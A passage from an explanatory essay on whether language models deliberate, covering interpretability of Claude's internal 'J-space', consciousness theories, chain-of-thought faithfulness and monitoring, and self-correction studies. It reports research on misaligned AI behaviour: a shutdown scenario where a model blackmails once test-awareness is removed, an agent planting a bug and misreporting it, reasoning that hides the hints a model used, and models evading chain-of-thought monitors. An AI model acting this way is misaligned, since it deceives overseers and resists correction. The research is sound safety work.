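The same division held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every kind of task, including those where the swap made no difference. So a word's presence in the J-space does not show that the model is using it for the task. Claude must also have represented the language outside the J-space, or it could not have kept writing in Spanish.

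In other cases, the information enters the J-space only when a task requires it. Claude can track the length of a line to break it in the right place, but the lens showed no numbers while it did this. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to "65", but the same replacement did not move the line break when Claude was only continuing the text.

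The researchers then removed most of the J-space's contents. At every token, across a band of layers, they set the ten most active patterns to zero, except those for words the model was likely to write next. In the strongest version, Claude's accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions, judged the sentiment of a text and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

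Researchers can therefore remove most of Claude's multi-step reasoning and keep its fluent writing. The J-space consists of patterns in the same activations that carry everything else, so the two do not take place in separate parts of the network. Somewhat unexpectedly, Claude could still pick the odd one out of a list after the removal, but it got worse at trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks Claude can still do "automatic" and suggest that the term could be defined as independence from the J-space. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks do not need the J-space, and they admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need it.

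In the paper's examples of ordinary text, the damaged model wrote what was plausible in general rather than what suited the particular context. A chatbot damaged this way could probably still tell the doctoral student about salaries and libraries and make a recommendation. Nobody has tested this, but the results are a reason not to treat fluent advice as a sign that the model reasoned about her case.

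Removing the J-space hurt Claude's performance on arithmetic word problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps held the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

### How competing readings settle

The comparison with automatic tasks comes from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our being aware of them, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, where all of these processes can use it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which information enters suddenly, which they call ignition. In this version, a faint image either sets off activity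 across much of the brain or soon fades. An image exactly at the threshold sometimes does one and sometimes the other.

To look for something like ignition in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues gave it a word that was partly one country and partly another. They blended the input numbers for two countries, such as France and China:

blend = (1 − *α*) · France + *α* · China

They put the blend at the end of sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit" and raised *α* from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured where the activations lay on the line from pure France to pure China. In the early layers, a blend with 30% China lay roughly 30% of the way along. From about layer 38, where the J-space begins to fill, the activations stayed close to one end, then switched abruptly to the other at some value of *α*. At the value where the two countries were balanced on average, the activations for most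 sentences were still close to one country, especially the part inside the J-space.

The network compares the two readings only in the weak sense that it is more likely to settle on the country that makes up more of the blend. Routes in the Sokoban network competed in a similar way. But a marble on a ridge also rolls to one side or the other because of a slight difference in where it started, without weighing anything. To weigh the readings, the network would have to represent something that counts in favour of each, and the sentence about the sister gives no reason to prefer either country.

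A better test would use a prompt that begins "My sister loves the Eiffel Tower and has always wanted to visit". If France then won with a smaller share of the blend, and lost this advantage when the experimenter removed "Eiffel Tower" from the activations, evidence would be affecting which reading won. That would be a kind of weighing, but not deliberation about what to do. It would be more like hearing a mumbled name as "Anna" because the listener expects Anna.

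Deliberation also requires a system to hold two or more options long enough to compare them. The J-space can hold two things at once. When Claude copied a sentence while thinking about both citrus fruits and farm animals, tokens that had words for one topic present also had words for the other 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent. Fruit and mental arithmetic overlapped less, with the fruit and the answer to the sum sharing a token only 9% of the time, against an expected 29%. The answer also ranked near the top of the lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when Claude had only the sum to do.

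Another experiment shows that an option the model does not pick can still influence its choice. Claude read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. When asked to name a country the sentence was not describing, Claude was about five times as likely to name France by mistake if "France" had been removed from the early part of the J-space. The removal hardly affected its ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. So Claude seems to use its representation of France to avoid naming France. France is a modelled alternative in a minimal sense, but Claude ruled it out because of the instruction, not by comparing its merits with those of other countries.

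### Considerations and objections

Some words in the J-space look like considerations in a decision. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the J-space, it did so in 13. Recognising that the scenario was staged therefore seems to have been one reason it did not attempt blackmail, though in most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

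Nanda is cautious about this result because removing these patterns also reduced how often the model wrote that it was being tested, from 71% of runs to 3%. What the model writes can affect what it does next. He still expects that removing the patterns also has a direct effect, because the unaltered model refused even in runs where it never mentioned a test.

An unspoken objection can also have no visible effect. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens right after that option, yet Claude went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. This looks like monitoring without control, in Nelson and Narens's terms.

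Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar when they told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The forbidden word nearly always appeared in the J-space. "Damn" also appeared there in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, but neither ever appeared when Claude was told to think about the thing. In the same model before post-training, the figures were 30% and 17%. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition. They have not shown that Claude's failure to suppress the thought, and not just the instruction, causes these words to appear, or that the words help Claude change course.

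### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with patterns for things it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there, even if nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training, in four steps:

1. They gave Haiku 4.5 about 10,000 tasks and stopped it partway through each one.
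2. They inserted a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write an answer with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to give the same answer from the unfinished task and the question alone.

The training covered only these answers, not the model's conduct in the tasks. The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In 27 test cases, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. In another 100, the model played a professional role, such as a medical consultant, with a hidden instruction to mislead the user. Another model graded the replies for dishonesty on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated both tests after removing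 words related to ethics and reflection from the J-space.

| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, removing those words undid most of the improvement and made no difference to the untrained model, so the trained model's honesty in that test depended on them. In the deceptive roles, removing them undid only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model worse.

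This does not show that the trained model reflects on its conduct unprompted. The words might work like an office sign that says "Be honest", which could improve people's behaviour without making them examine what they have done. To reflect, the model would have to register that the bug is fake and change its report for that reason. An experimenter could test for this by comparing reports about real and fake bugs to see whether the ethical words are more active when the bug is fake, and by removing "fake" from the J-space to see whether the confession also disappears. Nanda admires the technique but thinks it provides little evidence about the J-space in particular, since several other theories of how language models work could have suggested it.

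### How far to trust the lens

The lens can detect only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" is not one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens shows only "black". Gurnee and colleagues also found readings that they could not interpret, and they do not know what causes something to enter the J-space. They warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, so the absence of a word like "fake" from the readings does not show that a model is being honest.

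Another limit, especially important for deliberation, is that the lens lists concepts without showing how the model relates them. If it showed "Chicago", "Swarthmore", "salary" and "library" while a chatbot read about the two jobs, nobody could tell from the list which job had the better salary, or whether the model had compared the jobs.

Nanda and his collaborators built their own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts. They broadly reproduced the main findings, but the layers divided less cleanly and swapping a word had a weaker effect on what the model reported. Their experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks this may be because they made mistakes or because the model is less capable. He is convinced that language models have a working memory for intermediate results, and he considers the lens a rough way to read it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and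 to show others that are not there. He thinks these errors matter more when researchers swap or remove concepts than when they only read them, because an intervention adds the error to the model's activations. He would use the lens more to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour than to confirm them.

### A workspace, and perhaps a conscious one

For global workspace theorists, the J-space raises the question of whether Claude is conscious. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), hold that information becomes conscious simply by entering the workspace, so a machine could be conscious too. They set two criteria: global availability, the ability to select a piece of information and use it flexibly, as Claude does with "France", and self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about oneself and use it in reasoning. They think the J-space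 meets the first, and they see preliminary signs of the second, such as Claude's recognition that someone is testing its ethics.

They also call the J-space a "covert deliberation space". The term fits if it means a place where unspoken considerations can affect what the model does, as the blackmail experiment suggests. It is too strong if it implies that the model compares options, since none of these experiments demonstrates that.

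Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition remained to be shown, and asked for tests with ambiguous inputs and with two tasks at once. Anthropic added such tests, and Dehaene and Naccache accept that the results point to a system with limited capacity, though its limits may not be like those of the human brain. They note that loops between brain areas keep the human workspace active, whereas a language model has no loops within a forward pass and does nothing between requests. They think two things partly substitute for these loops. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, and the model reads back what it has written.

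Claude also lacks a body that could give it pleasure or pain, and conversations do not change its connections, so it has no lasting memory of its own past. Dehaene and Naccache think it is therefore likely to lack any sense of a continuous self. A system can still compare two jobs within one conversation despite these limits. But the lack of lasting memory matters for commitment in Bratman's sense, because an earlier plan cannot bind a chatbot that has no record of it.

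Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are less sure that the J-space is a workspace. They find strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They are not convinced that these representations form a unified stream, in which the current contents help determine what enters next. The representations might have little in common except that each promotes a word, which is the property the lens uses to identify them. A full global workspace would also have to connect specialised subsystems, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found any.

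Butlin and colleagues also rely on philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, action and report. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a given state. Butlin and colleagues call the study the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the internal mechanisms of language models, but it directly supports only access consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect the supposed further problem of experience to disappear once science has explained how conscious information is processed. Other theorists think experience requires living cells or the regulation of a body, in which case Claude could have access consciousness without experiencing anything. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain.

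Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, but they found that removing part of the J-space affected how Claude wrote about it. When asked for its stream of consciousness, Claude still wrote fluently, but its descriptions became detached and mechanical. The same happened when it described how a person felt on opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, whether or not Claude has any of its own.

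## Written reasoning: whether it produces the answer

Removing most of the J-space did much less damage to Claude's arithmetic when Claude wrote out its working, so the text seems to have made up for the missing activations. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer, and the result often reads like deliberation. The doctoral student's chatbot might write two pages comparing Chicago with Swarthmore before recommending Swarthmore. Those pages may have led to the recommendation, or the chatbot may have been bound to recommend Swarthmore as soon as it had read her message.

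### Text as working memory

A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another. Suppose a problem starts with the number 7 and applies 200 operations (double it, subtract 3, and so on), each to the previous result. A network with 80 layers that needs at least one layer per operation cannot finish in one pass unless it uses a shortcut. If it writes down each result, no pass has to do more than one operation.

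Writing helps because information in the network moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed there. A result that first appears in the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only as a token in the text, which becomes input to the next pass. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. This is far less than the thousands of numbers in the activations can hold, but it is enough to record an intermediate result such as 42.

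Writing out reasoning can make a model much more accurate. *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, a draft paper by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, reports that one version of GPT-3 solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic problems, and 78.7% when researchers added a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Buckner also describes an explanation by Prystawski, Li and Goodman, which is that models learn mostly from things that occur near each other in text. If some texts name a town's province and others name the province's language, but none names the town's language, a model can connect the town to the language by first writing down the province.

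Some of the benefit may not depend on what the words mean. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to write rows of dots before answering. The models reached 94% to 100% accuracy on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without the dots. A dot records no intermediate result, so it cannot lengthen the chain of steps, but each extra token lets the network do more computation in parallel. Better answers after a long text therefore do not prove that the model used the text's content.

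### How the text could be idle

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation to identify what this reward leaves out. Training encourages models to stay on topic and avoid falsehoods, because both usually help them get the answer right. It doesn't reward brevity, clarity, or stating a conclusion as soon as the model has reached one. A model could therefore settle on an answer immediately and still write three more pages of relevant, true text.

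Text can also help produce an answer without being faithful, that is, without reporting what produced the answer. The rows of dots are an extreme case, since the models needed them but nobody could learn anything by reading them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three levels of need and reports experiments on four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models. At every level, there were cases in which ordinary written reasoning failed to reveal what mattered. These results count against some researchers' hope that such reasoning would be informative whenever a model needed it, and would mislead mainly when the model had already worked out the answer internally. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers a reason to expect these failures. A model learns to write reasoning because it helps with the output, just as it learns its activations, and this doesn't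 guarantee that the reasoning is a complete account.

The important question for deliberation is whether the written reasoning helps cause the answer. Its faithfulness matters more to people who read it to find out why the model answered as it did.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", and examine the reasoning when the model switches to B. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a biased prompt could distort a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length also failed to mention hints that had influenced them.

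Suppose a model picks B, a wrong answer, on 10 of 100 questions. When given a hint pointing to B, it picks B on those 10 and on 40 more. Only the 40 matter, because the model picked B on the other 10 without the hint. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 40, it has left out a cause of the answer in as many as 30. The true number may be a little lower, because random sampling alone may have switched some answers to B. Researchers can estimate how many by asking the questions again without the hint.

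Hints that point to a wrong answer are more revealing than hints that point to the right one, which the model might have found by itself. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) used both kinds to test commercial models on medical questions. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) also varied the form of the hint. Some hints gave the equation that solved a problem but not its result, so the model still had to calculate it. The model could then need its written working to reach the answer, even if that working did not show where the equation came from.

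Models may also be more open in their reasoning than in the reply the user sees. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 99.3% of its reasoning texts but in 79.9% of its final answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%, and the other models were less consistent. These figures come from a keyword search, which is only a rough measure of faithfulness. For example, it could count a sentence that mentions the hint to reject it as an acknowledgment.

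In the job example, the planted cause could be a remark that the student's mother hopes she will choose Swarthmore. If the remark reverses the recommendation and the reasoning discusses only salaries and libraries, the reasoning is unfaithful. But the reasoning may still have contributed to the recommendation. The remark might have made the model list more points in Swarthmore's favour, and those points might have produced the recommendation. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning text.

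### Cutting and resampling

The simplest change is to cut the reasoning short and ask the model for an answer. Lanham and colleagues used this method in 2023 to check whether models relied on their reasoning. If a model gives the same answer after two steps as after ten, the last eight steps apparently didn't affect it.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability a model assigned to each answer after every reasoning step. Typically the model went through several passing guesses and then settled on one answer with high confidence, often within a single step. They call this point the commitment boundary. Later steps did not change the probability of the final answer, and stopping at the boundary could shorten the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. The steps before the boundary do seem to matter, because the model's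 preferred answer was still changing. So reasoning can affect the answer up to some point and then continue without affecting it.

Cutting a model's written reasoning short to see whether its answer changes has two weaknesses as a test. The model still has a few forward passes after the cut in which to finish working out the answer, so an unchanged answer does not prove that it had finished before the cut. A changed answer may be a reaction to the interruption, because reasoning that stops halfway is unusual input for a model.

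Resampling largely avoids the second problem. The experimenter replaces one sentence with another that the model might have written there, then lets the model continue to an answer. Because continuations vary by chance, the experimenter has to run many of them. Suppose 80 of 100 continuations recommend Chicago when the chatbot's sentence is "She cares most about research", but only 30 of 100 do when it is "She cares most about teaching". Changing the sentence has then changed the probability of a Chicago recommendation by 50 percentage points.

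Using resampling, Bogdan and colleagues found in *Thought Anchors* (2025) that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows. These sentences often set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step. An influential sentence about the student's priorities would be like one of the considerations a person weighs in Dennett's two-stage model, especially if it had less influence when both colleges offered equally good conditions for research. But resampling requires many runs per sentence, which takes a lot of computation with large models and long texts.

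### Decoding the answer early

Activations offer a more direct way to find out when a model has its answer. Boppana and colleagues studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and many of them require several steps. At successive points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

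- A probe predicted it from the activations so far. Probes that looked at only one token did little better than chance, so the researchers trained one that could combine information from many tokens.
- They stopped the model and forced it to pick an option.
- Another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer, and which.

They then compared how fast these predictions improved. If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole text, and the monitor's from 0.45 to 0.95, the slopes would be 0.1 and 0.5, and the gap between them 0.4. A gap near 0 means both gained accuracy at about the same rate.

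| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were already quite accurate when the reasoning began, while the monitor could not detect an answer until it appeared in the text. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of its performance. On the hard questions, all the methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The difference between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS, whose gap on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones.

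On an easy multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's final answer before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

Another question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the Python 2 answer, and its confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

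The Python question also shows why an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect. If the question had been about Python 2, the model might have made the same check, found nothing wrong and kept its answer. The probe's predictions would have been correct and high-confidence throughout, and the reasoning would have looked performative, even though it could have corrected a mistake. As with reflection that ends in endorsement, researchers need to know what the model would have done if the check had found a problem. They could plant a flaw in the model's preferred answer and see whether the model finds it while reasoning.

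*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an early commitment affects what a model does by intervening on a different kind of choice, whether to call an external tool. A probe could often decode this choice before the model wrote its reasoning. Steering the activations along the pattern for the decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new one instead of resisting it. In those cases the text looks more like advocacy than deliberation. Where reversals were rare, reasoning or something else may have kept the original decision in place.

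*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a related intervention that removed the pattern for the answer's token from the activations. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and, on a different task, in up to 55% of cases for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion. But a pattern tied to the answer's token may only make the model write that token, so the experiment is better evidence that the signal is real than that the model decided early.

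A planted hint or a steering pattern might create an early commitment that would not otherwise exist. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) looked for early commitments in an open model without using either. The reasoning was often sound step by step and took account of the premises, but the answer was not based on it. The study's evidence from activations is preliminary.

Other results suggest that probes make commitment look earlier than it is. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports tests on calculations that involve carrying digits. The researchers asked the model for its answer at many points in the written working and counted it as committed only once it gave the correct answer at that point and at every later one. This usually happened near the end, but a probe could detect information about the carried digits well before then.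 A probe can find information used to work out an answer, or an early tendency towards it, before the model would give that answer or stick to it.

### Why difficulty matters

These results fit the limit on serial steps. If one forward pass can retrieve the meaning of "New World Order", the text that follows adds little to the answer. A long calculation needs more steps than one pass allows, so the model has to write some of it down. Whether one pass is enough also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it, using the same MMLU questions. A probe could decode DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start of its reasoning. For the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

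Stronger models should therefore be able to do more without writing, and in 2026 they could. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that several properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

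At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, traced this ability largely to the stage before post-training. It improves as a model gets better at predicting text, which they measured by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without writing. Some changes to the network's architecture also improved reasoning without writing. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently made a change that lets its models compute for longer before each token of written reasoning, which would let the network take more steps per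 word.

A model can write less without deliberating less. AlphaZero compares moves without writing anything, and the Sokoban networks choose between routes in their activations. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning must either carry out intermediate steps inside the network or use a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the length of its text. But when a model writes less, people lose an easy way to check its reasoning. Some models replace most of the written reasoning with a few lists of numbers that they pass from one step to the next. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how well monitors could tell whether such models had relied on a hint. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words.

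### Talking to oneself

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates defines thinking as a conversation the soul has with itself, in which it asks and answers questions until it reaches an opinion. Buckner asks whether language models could provide this inner conversation in artificial systems. He starts from a dispute about children who talk to themselves. The psychologist Jean Piaget considered this an immature form of conversation that children outgrow. Lev Vygotsky thought it helps them solve problems and later turns into silent inner speech. For example, a child tying her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which reminds her of the order of the steps and keeps her attention on the laces.

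Buckner proposes that a language model could supply the inner speech of a larger system, whose other parts would read its sentences, act on them and report back in words. A robot built at Google worked roughly like this. When it failed to lift a block and received feedback that the block was too heavy, its language model generated a suggestion to look for a lighter one. Buckner does not claim that a text predictor becomes a reasoner just by writing to itself. He calls pure language models "agent smoothies" because they blend the perspectives of millions of authors. They have no lasting memories or stable goals, and a user can make one switch back and forth between incompatible opinions by repeatedly telling it that it is wrong.

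Another of his examples, Tree of Thoughts, comes close to the search in AlphaZero. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a language model might propose several first steps, including 10 × 13 = 130 and 13 − 9 = 4. An evaluation step can rule out the first, because the remaining 4 and 9 can't bring 130 to 24. The second leaves 4, 4 and 10, so the system can try 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24. The system kept up to five candidates at each stage and solved 74% of its puzzles, while GPT-4 alone solved 7.3%.

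Here the written options meet the conditions in the four questions. The system represents several candidates and whether each can still reach 24, and that assessment determines which ones it pursues. As with AlphaZero, programmers wrote the search procedure. An ordinary reasoning model has no such procedure around it, so we need experiments like resampling to find out whether its text works in a similar way.

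Keshet's objection to systems that select among several solutions also applies to Tree of Thoughts, because the model never endorses a solution as its own conclusion. Buckner partly agrees, because he thinks a language model on its own lacks the stable perspective it would need to endorse anything.

The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan doubts that inner speech could coordinate different parts of the mind, even in people. An episode of inner speech would have to be an imagined sound and also carry a meaning that those parts could use, and he does not think it can be both. Buckner considers this partly an engineering question for artificial systems. Networks are good at translating between text and images, for instance, so other components may be able to use a language model's sentences. If they cannot, the system will need more parts to interpret and check those sentences.

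Buckner also rejects the stronger view that all reasoning is inner speech. Some people report almost no inner speech, and it is implausible that they cannot reason. In one study, such people did worse than others at judging rhymes and remembering words, but had no significant difficulty switching between tasks.

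## Second looks: whether models catch and correct their own errors

During training, an early version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. It squared both sides twice, reached an equation containing *x*⁴, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returned to the original equation and began squaring again. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) presents the passage as an example of a model learning to rethink.

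Checking was a good idea, because squaring can introduce false solutions. If *a* is 3, the *x*⁴ equation has four real roots, which add up to 0, but only one of them, 1, solves the original equation. The model's second attempt begins with the same steps as its first, and the printed excerpt ends before the model gives an answer, so readers can't tell whether the second look changed anything.

DeepSeek had not shown the model examples of such passages at this stage. It rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Partway through training, the model suddenly began to write "wait" more often. Over the full run, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the more frequent use of the word may not have caused the improvement. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek later made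 its descriptions less anthropomorphic in response to peer reviewers.

### Fixing and spoiling answers

Suppose a model answers 100 problems, reviews each answer, and then gives a final one. The totals in this table are roughly those of Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, but the split into four cells is invented.

| First answer | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 1 | 81 |
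| Wrong | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Five second looks turned a wrong answer right, one turned a right answer wrong, and 94 made no difference to correctness. If *p* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers the model fixes, and *b* the share of right answers it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) · *f* − *p* · *b*

Here the model corrects 5/19 of its wrong answers (*f* = 26%) and spoils 1/81 of its right ones (*b* = 1.2%), so accuracy rises by four points. Because a good model has many more right answers than wrong ones, a small *b* can cancel the gain from a much larger *f*. In this case, a *b* of just over 6% would leave accuracy unchanged.

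Someone who knows the answers can remove that risk by sending back only the 19 wrong ones. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers, and the resulting reasoning models check their work without being asked.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often those checks succeed. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line that contained a possible answer, and the researchers counted the text between each possible answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text,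 depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% understates how well the models corrected themselves, because most first answers were already right and the models often confirmed the same answer several times. On average, 18.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers were wrong and its accuracy rose by 3.5 points, so it must have corrected at least 18% of its wrong answers. Second looks helped it most on the easiest set, where its accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, which means it corrected at least two thirds of its wrong answers. (Some of these apparent corrections may be marking errors, since human checkers disagreed with about 6% of the marked answers.) On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%.

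Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection, and the larger one gained 4.6 and 0.3. But both had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so they may have picked up the habit of checking before this training. The method also counts only second looks that follow a complete answer. If a model learns to catch a slip halfway through a calculation, the method counts the gain as a better first answer. The results therefore don't show how much reinforcement learning improves correction before the first complete answer.

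Training on examples of successful correction did not help much either. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on sets of solutions, varying the share that included a corrected wrong answer from 0% to 100%. The chance of a right answer following a wrong one stayed at about 5% for one model and 4% for the other, regardless of the share.

### The model's own mistakes and other people's

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't recognise the error, or because it never starts checking. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the error was "The answer is 3." The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but when Tsui wrote the same words into the model's reply and let it continue, it ended the reply without correcting them.

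Tsui defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in only 20 when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in correct answers. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

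Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not start to do so on their own. Tsui traced this to their training examples, which rarely contain words like "wait" and "hmm", whereas the typical example in two large collections of reasoning models' responses contains 30 to 170 of them. When Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors, its blind spot shrank by 76%. This suggests that reinforcement changed, among other things, how readily a model starts a second look, whether or not it succeeds.

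Every reply in this test contained an error, so the 89.3% does not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. The two conditions also differ in where the model starts writing, as well as in whose error it is. After the user's error, the model starts a new reply, while after its own, it continues from the end of a finished sentence, where replies often stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. When Tsui presented models' own natural errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most natural errors therefore went uncorrected whether they appeared in the model's reply or the user's message, perhaps because the models lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

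Seeing its own answer can also make a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again, usually with advice from a supposed second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when "xx" had replaced it. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden were due to chance, since the model was in effect answering afresh. Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement, giving advice that contradicted its first answer more weight than probability theory justifies.

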